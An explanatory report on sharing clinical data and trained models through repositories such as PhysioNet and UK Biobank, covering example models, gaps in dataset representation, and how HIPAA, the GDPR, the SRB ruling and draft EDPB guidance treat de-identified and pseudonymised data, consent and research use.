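# Sharing clinical data and models through open repositories: privacy, data governance and regulation

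## What clinical repositories hold and why they are shared

A clinical data repository is an archive, usually online, through which hospitals and research bodies let outsiders use patient data. Staff recorded most of these data while treating patients, and the rest came from volunteers in studies. Researchers use the archives to study disease and, increasingly, to build and test machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task, such as spotting pneumonia on an X-ray, from thousands of examples. Many repositories also distribute the finished models.

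Clinical repositories hold tables of diagnoses, test results and drug doses, the notes that doctors and nurses type, scans, genomes and trained models. They also hold waveforms, which are continuous signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. A single hospital stay can produce several of these, as in MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes records on 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. The tables list their laboratory tests, prescriptions, infusions and billing codes. Companion datasets hold free-text notes and chest X-rays under the same patient codes, so a user can read an X-ray beside the blood results from the same day.

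Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) manage PhysioNet, the platform that hosts MIMIC. PhysioNet takes datasets from many contributors and lets users download them, most freely and some only after checks on the user. UK Biobank gathers its own data by following half a million British volunteers. It has scanned 100,000 of them, producing more than a billion images, and researchers analyse the data on its cloud platform. Our Future Health, a newer British volunteer programme, keeps its data in a secure research environment, where approved users can analyse the data but cannot take it out. By June 2026 that environment held questionnaire answers from 2.02 million people, according to Our Future Health's *New and enhanced data sets added to our researcher database* (2026).

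Other archives serve one field. *Assessing the Evolution and Influence of Medical Open Databases on Biomedical Research* (2026) lists the Cancer Imaging Archive, which opened in 2011, and OpenNeuro, which holds brain recordings. Some hospitals have released large stand-alone sets of chest X-rays, and the best known are ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR. Some medical data and models are on general sites, including Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, and Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can post models and datasets from any field. ECGBench, a catalogue on Hugging Face, lists public ECG datasets with their origin and access terms.

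### The parties and the basic terms

A release involves four parties. The patient is the person the data describe. The data holder is the hospital, biobank or other body that has the data and decides whether to share them. The repository stores and distributes them, and the user analyses them. For MIMIC, the data holder is a Boston hospital, the repository is run by an MIT laboratory, and the user might be a doctoral student in London. UK Biobank is both data holder and repository.

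A direct identifier is a value that identifies one person by itself, such as a name or a health-service number. A quasi-identifier does not identify anyone by itself but can single a person out when combined with others. For example, a postcode may have many 61-year-old residents but only one who had a liver transplant in March. De-identified data have had identifiers removed to a stated standard, but the people in them may still be identifiable.

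In pseudonymised data, codes replace the identifiers, but somebody keeps the key or other information that links the codes to people. Under EU law, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified person or to one who could be identified by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A file can easily be de-identified without being anonymous, although people often use the terms interchangeably, including in press releases.

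In practice, a model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model an example, such as a scan, compares the output with the known answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Publishing the weights means posting that list as a file. Anyone who downloads it can run, probe and alter the model.

A model file contains no patient records as such, but its weights can retain details of individual training records, which researchers call memorisation. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask users to treat any model built from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source data, whereas on a general hub the uploader chooses the terms.

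### PhysioNet from magnetic tape to 400 datasets

PhysioNet grew out of a collection of ECG recordings that researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital began to digitise in 1975, intending from the start to give them away. According to Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, they expected fewer than a dozen groups to want the tapes, but they mailed about 100 copies in the decade after 1980.

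The set was small by present standards, with 48 half-hour recordings and about 109,000 heartbeats, all labelled by the team (Clifford, 2026, *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*). The team had picked recordings that existing software was likely to misread, which made the set a good test. According to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, it later became part of a US federal requirement for evaluating commercial algorithms. A CD-ROM edition followed in 1989, and the website opened in 1999 with money from the US National Institutes of Health.

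Most of the growth is recent. Clifford counted 215 open databases in June 2025, with more than 15 terabytes of data, and over 150 more that require vetted access. MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* puts the total above 400 and says contributors supplied most of them after 2020. PhysioNet reports more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries, and more than 49,000 articles since 2001 that refer to its resources. Merchant reports over 15,000 citing publications for the latest full year, so if the two counts are comparable, nearly a third of the total comes from that year. MIMIC has also grown. Its third version covered just over 40,000 intensive-care patients, and its fourth covers 65,366, plus a much larger number of patients who came only to the emergency department or an ordinary ward.

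Experts could label every beat in 48 ECG recordings, but they can't do that for the newest collection, which has over 10 million. Clifford points out that users now rely on labels from older algorithms and can repeat those algorithms' mistakes.

### One model's path to the clinic

The National Lung Screening Trial was a US study of low-dose CT screening for lung cancer. The US National Cancer Institute shares the trial's scans with approved projects through its Cancer Data Access System (CDAS). Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) used these scans to train Sybil, a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one scan, without smoking history or a radiologist's markings.

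Mikhael and colleagues tested Sybil on 6,282 trial scans held out of training, 8,821 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and 12,280 from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random person who goes on to develop cancer above a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For cancer within a year, Sybil's AUC was 0.92, 0.86 and 0.94 on the three sets, respectively. They then made the model public.

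Other hospitals could now try Sybil on their own patients, and several did. AuntMinnie's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* reports that a team at Seoul National University Hospital found it promising for heavy smokers. Earlier US tests had used cohorts that were more than 90% White, so the University of Illinois ran Sybil on 2,092 scans from a screening programme whose participants were 62% Black. The AUC was 0.94 at one year and fell to 0.79 at six, according to ecancer's *Study validates AI lung cancer risk model Sybil in predominantly Black population* (2025). Only 68 of those patients had developed cancer, so these estimates are quite imprecise.

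*Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports a lower one-year AUC for Sybil, 0.666, in hospital patients who already had persistent lung nodules. Many of those patients had scans with contrast dye, unlike the scans in Sybil's training set, but excluding them raised the AUC only to 0.678. Telling which suspicious nodules are cancerous is probably harder than finding the rare cancer in a screened population.

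The University of Illinois is enrolling a planned 2,500 patients in a prospective study in which some participants see their own Sybil score. The study, registered as *Advancing Precision-Based Lung Cancer Screening*, is non-randomised and assesses feasibility and acceptability, so it won't establish whether the score saves lives.

Researchers at Stanford University built and published a dataset of 10,030 labelled heart-ultrasound videos and a model, EchoNet, that measures how well the heart pumps. Stanford HAI's *Proving AI in the Clinic* reports that the model later beat sonographers in a blinded randomised trial. Stanford researchers also worked on the trial, so it is weak evidence for what the public release added.

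The AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), was trained on MIMIC. Its developers estimated that it could cut sepsis deaths by 10%. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* set out a trial in two London hospital trusts in which the doctors on duty would not see the system's advice. A bedside study was due to finish in June 2023. Its registry entry from February 2023, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), lists the status as unknown.

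### What sharing gains

The most obvious benefit of sharing is that other researchers can check the work. CDAS lists a project that aims to rebuild Sybil from the same trial scans and compare the results with the published figures, which would be impossible if the scans had stayed with the original team.

PhysioNet runs annual competitions, called Challenges, in which roughly 100 teams work on one clinical problem. Clifford, who leads them, says teams must submit their training code along with the trained model. The organisers retrain the model to see whether they get the same result, then score it on test data that they never release.

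Sharing data does not by itself ensure that researchers release their code or report results by subgroup. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies that used a public database from a Chinese children's hospital. Only two released any code, and none reported results separately by age, sex or other subgroup.

Sharing also lets developers test a model on patients from elsewhere. A sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, was already in wide use when an independent check found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. A public dataset is one way to run such a check before a model is widely used.

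PULSE-HF, a recent model that predicts from an ECG whether a heart-failure patient will worsen within a year, seems to have used MIMIC for testing rather than development. The Jameel Clinic writes that MIMIC gave rise to the model, but the abstract of *Forecasting left ventricular systolic dysfunction in heart failure with artificial intelligence* describes development at one hospital and testing at two others, and MIT IMES's *Can AI help predict which heart-failure patients will worsen within a year?* names the three sources as two Boston hospitals and MIMIC-IV. By contrast, *AI-PPG for pre-screening of reduced left ventricular ejection fraction* describes a heart-function model that Finnish and Polish researchers trained on MIMIC-III and then tested on a separate group of newly recruited patients.

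Repositories also serve people who cannot get usable data from a hospital. Tom Pollard, now PhysioNet's technical director, was a PhD student in London around 2009. Merchant describes how Pollard worked beside a hospital full of data that nobody had prepared for research, found MIMIC online and based his dissertation on it. Companies use repositories too. In June 2025 the National Cancer Institute approved a request from the firm Qure.ai to look for missed cancers in the lung-trial scans, according to CDAS's *Detecting additional lung cancers on chest computed tomography (CT) using artificial intelligence* (2025).

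UK Biobank had more than 21,000 researchers in 60 countries on its platform by July 2025 and gave free computing time to those in poorer settings (Business Report, 2025). *Genomic stewardship in Alzheimer's disease* used a better measure than the number of researchers, tracing 422 papers that used data from a controlled-access archive of Alzheimer's genomes. About half came from groups outside the consortia that had produced the data.

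Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at Berkeley, told Merchant that slow and costly access kills the riskiest ideas first. In *Obermeyer Written Testimony*, Obermeyer (2025) told the US Congress that public benchmarks drive competition by letting everyone see who is ahead. He also called for strict legal enforcement to protect privacy. Most of the evidence in favour of sharing consists of papers, users and citations. These are good signs of activity but much weaker evidence of whether patients fared better, and nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the data.

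### Who is missing from the data

In principle, pooling data from many places should give models a wider range of patients to learn from. In practice a few countries supply most of the data. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that 70% of the tasks in imaging competitions used data from the United States and 16% used data from China, against 1.3% for South America and 1.0% for Africa. (One task can draw on several countries, so the shares overlap.)

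Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *State of Abdominal CT Datasets*, reviewed 46 public sets of abdominal scans and traced 75.3% to North America and Europe. They also found 59.1% case reuse, meaning that many apparently separate datasets share patients. A developer who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another may wrongly believe that the test patients are new to the model.

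Public dermatology datasets under-represent people with dark skin. People with the two darkest skin types make up 31.2% of dermatology visits worldwide but 5.8% of the images in public datasets, according to *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026). The second figure is partly an estimate, because hardly any of the images had a skin-type label and the researchers used models to fill in the rest. Moderate labelling errors would not close the gap.

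Chest X-ray datasets differ in the age and sex of their patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the posterior-anterior views in the four well-known sets and found that patients were mostly over 65 in PadChest and mostly between 40 and 65 in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, with a marked male majority in CheXpert. MIMIC-CXR does not include age or sex, so users have to get them by linking to MIMIC-IV.

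Intensive-care records are a little more spread out, with public databases from Amsterdam, Bern and Zhejiang as well as the United States, but these are all rich or fairly rich health systems. Clinical testing is similarly concentrated. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Western Europe, North America and East Asia account for 81% of the AI trials it could place geographically. More sharing by hospitals that already share data would not close these gaps.

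### Copies and detail

Once a user has downloaded a dataset or model weights, the repository has no sure way of getting them back. It can close the download page and ask people to delete their files, but copies remain on laptops, university servers and backups, and a careless user can pass one on. In March 2026 UK Biobank responded to a Guardian story about researchers who had unintentionally posted de-identified participant data when publishing their code.

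The details that make a clinical record useful very often make the patient recognisable too. Johnson and colleagues shifted all of each patient's dates in MIMIC into the next century by the same random number of days. This preserves the order and spacing of events, such as a four-hour gap between two blood tests, which researchers need to study treatment. But two patients who both appear under the year 2130 may have come years apart, so a researcher cannot follow an outbreak through the wards. The preserved spacing could also help identify a patient. Somebody who knows that a neighbour went into hospital twice, eleven days apart, for a particular operation could search for that sequence. How often anyone does so is disputed.

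Some projects release different parts of their data under different access rules. The Bridge2AI voice project links recordings of people's voices to their health, and US privacy rules count a voice print as an identifier. According to PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026), the project shares measurements computed from the recordings on PhysioNet, but researchers who want the raw audio must apply separately and get their institution's sign-off. This protects the speakers better, but a researcher with a new way of measuring hoarseness may have to go through the longer process to try it if the shared measurements don't capture what it needs.

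## Working out whether the data are personal in law

Before releasing patient records, a hospital has to work out whether privacy law still covers them once the names are removed. If the law treats the records as information about identifiable people, the hospital needs a legal ground for sharing them and owes the patients certain duties. If not, privacy law doesn't stop the hospital from posting the file on the open web. US and EU law set different tests for this, so the same file can be covered by privacy law in the EU but not in the US.

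### HIPAA: a fixed list or an expert's opinion

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to protected health information, which is roughly any health information that someone could tie to a person, when it is held by covered entities or their business associates. Covered entities are health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and the doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. Business associates are contractors who handle patient information for them. A university laboratory or start-up that gets a copy of the data for its own research is usually neither, so HIPAA mostly limits what the hospital may share and has much less effect on what the recipient does with it.

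Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, describe the two methods by which a hospital can de-identify records and so take them out of HIPAA. The more common one is Safe Harbor, under which the hospital removes 18 categories of identifier. Most of these are direct identifiers:

- names, phone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
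- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device serial numbers
- fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, code or characteristic.

The list also includes dates and places. The hospital may keep only the year of a date, and it must put everyone over 89 into a single age group. It must remove any location more specific than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

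The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify somebody, alone or in combination with other information. This condition is fairly weak, because a hospital that never looked for a problem can still meet it. Tonekaboni and colleagues think that evidence that a trained model reproduces patient details could count as such knowledge, though they call the point legally uncertain.

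Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove does not include diagnoses, operations, drugs or blood results. A Safe Harbor file can therefore hold a patient's whole medical history, year by year, and that history may be unique.

The other method, Expert Determination, suits researchers who need exact dates or finer geography. Someone with suitable statistical training must determine, and document, that the risk of identification is "very small". The rule sets no numerical threshold, so experts choose their own. They must consider whether an anticipated recipient could identify people from the data, alone or with other reasonably available information. An expert might therefore approve a file for one university under contract but reject the same file for a public website.

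Under both HIPAA de-identification methods, the hospital may leave a code on each record so that it can identify the patient later. It must not derive the code from the patient's details, for example by scrambling a Social Security number, and it must not share the key. Pseudonymised records can therefore count as de-identified under HIPAA, even though the hospital could easily re-identify the patients.

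HIPAA also has a halfway category, the limited data set, for researchers who need details that Safe Harbor excludes. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and the other direct identifiers but may keep full dates, towns and postcodes. The result is still protected health information. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and only with recipients who sign a data use agreement promising, among other things, not to identify or contact the patients.

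### Personal data in the EU, and the SRB ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations in every sector, including start-ups and universities outside healthcare. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Health data belong to a special category that organisations may use only under listed exceptions. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but the GDPR has no equivalent of Safe Harbor, so a hospital cannot rely on deleting a set list of fields to make data anonymous.

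The general test is whether a person can be identified by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology available. Lawyers long disagreed about how this test applied to coded data. Some argued that the data were personal for everybody as long as anybody held the key, and others that it depended on who held the data.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this question in September 2025. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failed banks, which had asked the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they were due compensation. The SRB sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions,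 agreed. A lower court then annulled the EDPS's decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU set that judgment aside and sent the case back. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court accepted that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data are then not personal for that recipient. But the Court also held that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte even if the data were not personal for Deloitte. The duty to inform arises when an organisation collects data, so the relevant question was whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters.

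The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. Ropes & Gray's *It's All Relative* explains that the judges considered that regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's, so the ruling also applies to hospitals. A hospital that sends coded records to a research institute may therefore be sending data that are anonymous for the institute, yet still have to tell its patients where the records went.

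### Whose point of view counts

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a draft method for applying the ruling. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), updates advice from 2014. It was open for comment until 30 October, so details may change (Stephenson Harwood, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Data holders who judged a dataset anonymous under the old advice do not have to redo that assessment, although the Board recommends periodic checks.

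The holder first works out from whose point of view the data must be anonymous. For an organisation that acts on the hospital's instructions, such as a cloud company storing the file, the hospital's point of view applies. The data are personal in the company's hands because they are personal in the hospital's, even if the company's staff have no idea who the patients are. The Board contrasts this with an independent institute that receives excerpts from patient records, chooses its own purposes and never returns the data. In that case, the holder considers what the institute itself could do to identify the patients.

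The Board calls the people and bodies who could play a part in identifying someone "relevant entities". Its list includes rogue employees, neighbours and colleagues, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unscrupulous companies and criminals. Not all of them matter in every case, because they differ in what they know about the patient and whether they have access to the file. A neighbour, for example, may know a great deal about a patient but have no access to the file.

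For each entity, the holder considers whether that entity could realistically identify people, alone or with help. If a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire a specialist, the specialist's methods count. The Board also advises against arguing that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the data become personal for the recipient too.

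The likelihood of identification has to be "insignificant in reality", not zero. The Board takes this phrase from the Court, and neither has set a numerical threshold. The likelihood must be insignificant for every patient in the file. If one patient is identifiable, the holder has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles that patient's records separately.

### The three criteria

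A holder can run the technical assessment in two ways. The contextual approach considers what each relevant entity can actually access and do. The simplified approach checks whether anyone who had the file and the right extra information could re-identify people. It is quicker, but it may lead a holder to treat data as personal when the law would not. The contextual approach follows the legal test more closely, but a holder who overlooks something a recipient could do may wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. The Board suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a problem appears.

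Both approaches use the same three criteria. A file meets one of them, No Record Isolation, if no combination of its values belongs to only one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the Board's example, a table of five patients with their sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune diagnosis. Every row is unique, so the table fails. Most detailed clinical files will also fail, because each extra column makes a row more likely to be unique.

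A file fails the No Linkage criterion if someone could match one of its records, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. Adding small errors to the data does not reliably prevent this, because good matching methods tolerate them. The Board thinks records of patients' temporary physiological states might meet the criterion, provided that many patients have similar values and the values change over time.

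A file meets the No Inference criterion if nobody can use it to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one is liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the file rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population at large.

The Board offers a test for the last condition. The holder takes the original records and a copy without one patient, John Smith, anonymises both in the same way, and tries to infer something about Smith from each result. If the inference works equally well without Smith's record, it comes from knowledge about people like Smith. If it works only with that record, the published data relate to Smith. For example, if a hospital publishes survival rates for smokers and non-smokers, a reader can infer that a neighbour who smokes is at higher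 risk. The figures would be nearly the same if the neighbour had never been a patient, so the condition is met. A holder that has already deleted the original records can argue instead that the same conclusion was available from general knowledge.

Aggregated data can still reveal information about individuals. The Board considers a chart of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Somebody who knows those three facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the data, may still learn the diagnosis, most easily when everyone in the group has the same disease. Knowing only that somebody is in the data can also be revealing. The Board's example is membership of a rowing club. Being in a file from an HIV clinic would reveal a diagnosis. The Board also applies No Inference to trained models and synthetic records.

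An attack counts only if the attacker can tell when it has worked. In another of the Board's examples, someone estimates the salaries of all the staff in a large organisation and gets one right, but cannot tell which one. That correct guess does not make the file fail the anonymity test.

### When a file fails a criterion

A file that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and one that doesn't may still be found anonymous after further analysis. If a file fails No Record Isolation, the holder checks whether a unique row leads to a person. PPC Land describes the Board's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the data can still be anonymous because nothing connects the answers to anyone. If a file fails No Linkage, the holder tests the joined records against the criteria again. A file that fails a criterion under the simplified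 approach may meet it under the contextual one if nobody with access to the file could get the extra information that an attack needs.

The Board works through a health example of this kind. A research institute has a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and has deleted the original personal data. Anyone who knew those three details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to their record. The institute has strong security but cautiously assumes that the table might leak one day. The people it thinks might have access are its own members, accidental recipients, hackers, the authorities, and anyone who might get the table from them. None of these people would know who was in the table. The members never treated the patients, and nobody kept a record of who was included. Friends and relatives might know,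 but the institute considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach them. It concludes that no relevant entity could make the link.

The step about friends and relatives seems the weakest, because a thief might publish a stolen file instead of selling it quietly, and relatives could then download it. The Board itself advises holders to build safety margins into contextual assessments, partly because it expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

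The lawyers Roussanov, Vibbert and Vermosen (2026), in *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, apply the method to drug trials and argue that coded patient data sent by a trial site may be anonymous for the sponsor. This may be optimistic, because sponsors' monitors routinely visit trial sites and compare the coded data with the patients' original records. The argument looks stronger for an academic collaborator who has no such access.

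### Why a contract counts for less than a legal ban

The Court has held that a holder can disregard a means of identification if the law prohibits it and the likelihood of anyone using it is therefore insignificant. The Board accepts this as a starting assumption, since most people obey the law. The assumption can be overturned by evidence, for example that the authorities rarely enforce the ban, that someone would gain by breaking it, or that people have broken similar bans before. The ban may have no effect on people outside the reach of European courts.

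The Board does not extend that assumption to contractual promises, because the parties can revise or ignore a contract. Reliable, verifiable and enforceable contract terms can support technical protections, but the holder still has to examine what the recipient could do. A repository therefore cannot make a downloadable dataset anonymous just by having every user sign a promise not to re-identify patients. The UK Biobank researchers who accidentally posted participant data had agreed to terms of access. Stephenson Harwood expects that some organisations will have to revisit existing data flows because of the Board's position.

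The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation on the reuse of health records, bans people who get data through its new system from trying to re-identify patients. The regulation is still in its transition period.

### The attempt to change the definition

While the Board was drafting, the European Commission was trying to change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have added that information is not personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. Data would also not have become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify people. The Commission also wanted power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

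Supporters saw the change as a way to put the SRB ruling into the statute and stop regulators from reading the GDPR too broadly. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), for example, criticises the authorities for turning the GDPR into a "law of everything". The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the proposal went well beyond the ruling. PPC Land reports that they objected mainly to the clause about later recipients, because the Court had found that otherwise anonymous data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to someone who can identify the people. Under the Commission's text, an institute could have treated coded hospital records as non-personal while passing them to a company that could match them to names.

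The Council, which represents the member states, did not accept the new definition. Its presidency removed the definition in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that several governments regarded the definition as a "substantial change" to the law. The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal.

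A compromise of 3 September revived the idea in a narrower form. It kept the general definition but added that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. It keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which it had not done by late October.

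The SRB ruling applies in the meantime, so dropping the Commission's definition does not make coded data personal for everyone again. For hospitals and repositories, it is still unsettled how far an organisation must answer for what later recipients can do.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and it defines personal data in much the same way. The EDPB's guidelines and the SRB ruling do not bind UK courts or regulators, although courts may take the ruling into account. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises UK organisations to read the guidelines alongside the Information Commissioner's anonymisation guidance, which the regulator updated in 2025. The Commissioner also accepts that the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's.

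The GDPR has no general ban on re-identification, but the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. In the EDPB's terms, this is a prohibition by law rather than by contract, but it is little use against someone who downloads the data in a country where nobody will enforce it.

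### One file in three places

Suppose a hospital has a file of 30,000 admissions. Each row has a random code, the patient's sex and year of birth, the first three digits of the postcode, the diagnosis, and the exact dates of admission and discharge. The hospital keeps a separate key that links the codes to names. It sends a copy of the file without the key to an independent research institute, and later somebody proposes posting the file on a public site. The table gives the legal status of the data at each stage for a US hospital under HIPAA and for an EU hospital under the GDPR.

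| Stage | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital holds the file and the key | Protected health information, because of the exact dates | Personal data in the special category |
| Independent institute holds a copy without the key | Limited data set, still protected; the institute must sign a data use agreement | Still personal for the hospital; anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way to identify anyone |
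| Anyone can download the file | Not allowed in this form; the hospital must first meet Safe Harbor or Expert Determination | Anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone who might download it |

At the first stage, the two laws treat the key differently. If the US hospital reduced the dates to years, the file would meet Safe Harbor even if the hospital kept the key. If the EU hospital made the same change, it would still hold personal data. Destroying the key might not change that, since the hospital could match rows against its own patient records.

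At the second stage, whether the data are personal for the institute depends on what else it holds. If it has only the file and no legal right to demand the key, the data may well be anonymous for it. If it also holds a regional register with names and admission dates, it could link the two, and the data would be personal. Security matters too, because a neighbour who remembers when a patient went into hospital could use that to find the patient's record only if they saw the file.

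When a hospital publishes a dataset openly, a patient's neighbours, employer, former spouse and insurer can all get it, as can any journalist interested in a well-known patient. The hospital can no longer limit its assessment to a few named recipients, and anything these people already know about a patient is extra information that someone could combine with the data. A neighbour who remembers when a woman was admitted, for example, could probably find her row.

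Cutting the dates to years would satisfy Safe Harbor for the US hospital if the postcode area was large enough and the hospital knew of no remaining way to identify anyone. HIPAA would then no longer apply to the file, so it would not stop a member of the public from trying to identify the patients. Cutting the dates might not be enough for the EU hospital. If the neighbour knows that the woman was a patient that year, and all three women of her age and area in the file had breast cancer, the neighbour learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

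An assessment can also go out of date. If a new register or matching method makes the patients identifiable, the data become personal and the GDPR applies again. The institute could delete its copy or tighten access, but neither step would help if the file was already public.

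## Getting permission to share: consent, opt-outs and transfers abroad

If patient records are still personal data, a European hospital needs both a legal ground for using personal data and an exception for health data before it can release them. Even if the records are no longer personal data, an ethics board may ask what staff told the patients and whether the release could harm them. English law adds a separate duty of confidentiality between doctor and patient, so a release can comply with data protection law and still breach confidence.

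### Asking the patient

Specific consent covers one described study. It works for a drug trial but not for a repository, because future studies have not yet been planned and so cannot be described. Broad consent covers a field of research, and dynamic consent means asking participants again for each new project, often through an app or website.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) accept both broad and dynamic consent. The Board issued them in April as a consultation draft and took comments until 25 June. Under the draft, a hospital may ask for consent to "medical research in the field of oncology" but not to "scientific research" in general. It must also compensate for the breadth of the consent, for example by publishing details of every project, setting an expiry date or having an independent body review new uses.

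The Board gives the example of university hospitals that pool treatment records under a consent covering a list of medical disciplines. The hospitals add a patient's new records to the pool for five years, then ask for consent again. They can keep using records already in the pool for a longer, stated period. To add a discipline, they tell the patients and ask for their consent. An ethics committee also approves each project.

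Consent must be freely given. The Board thinks most patients can refuse freely, but it tells researchers not to rely on consent from people whose illness severely affects their capacity to give it, which includes many intensive-care patients. A hospital could ask the survivors later, but its archive would then lack the patients who died, making it unusable for predicting death.

A signed form agreeing to take part in a study may not meet the GDPR's conditions for consent. If a patient withdraws GDPR consent, earlier uses of the data remain lawful, but the holder must stop using the data and, unless it has another legal ground, delete or anonymise them. Removing the patient's influence from a model already trained on the data is a separate technical problem.

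### Using records without consent in the EU

Most hospital archives rely on a legal basis other than consent. A public hospital can often rely on a law that gives it a research task in the public interest, as can a private body if the law covers its work. A company or charity may instead rely on its legitimate interests, after weighing them against those of the patients. The Board gives research, including commercial research, considerable weight in that balance.

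For health data, the holder needs explicit consent or an EU or national law that permits research use with suitable safeguards, in addition to one of these grounds. The EDPB lists such laws in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany and elsewhere. Member states may add their own conditions for health and genetic data, so a release that is lawful in one may need an extra approval in another.

The GDPR normally stops an organisation from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, but it presumes that later scientific research is compatible. A hospital that recorded blood results to treat patients can therefore pass them to a university for research without a compatibility test, although both still need legal grounds for processing the data. Research can also justify keeping data for longer and refusing requests for erasure, but only if erasure would probably make the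 research impossible or seriously impair it.

The Board wants these allowances to apply only to genuine research. Its draft lists six signs of such research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. Work that shows all six is presumed to be research. If any are missing, those doing the work must explain why it should still count. A retailer's study of its customers for marketing, for example, does not qualify.

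Repositories can count as research too, but the Board's examples all have rules about who can use them and for what purpose. If a site gives personal data to any visitor, its operators would struggle to show that it serves research, because they don't know what visitors do with the data.

### What American ethics boards ask

In the United States, the Common Rule governs most federally funded research on people. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, checks a study's risks and consent process. Many universities apply the same review to studies without federal funding.

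The rule covers living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A student who downloads a de-identified dataset is therefore usually not doing human-subjects research, although the university may want its board to confirm this. Creating the dataset can be human-subjects research, because somebody has to work with the identifiable records first.

A board can waive consent for that step only if it finds that the research carries no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without identifiable data, and that the waiver won't harm patients' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, patients should receive information afterwards. HIPAA allows a similar waiver of the patient's written authorisation. For MIMIC, the Boston hospital's board waived consent and approved the sharing.

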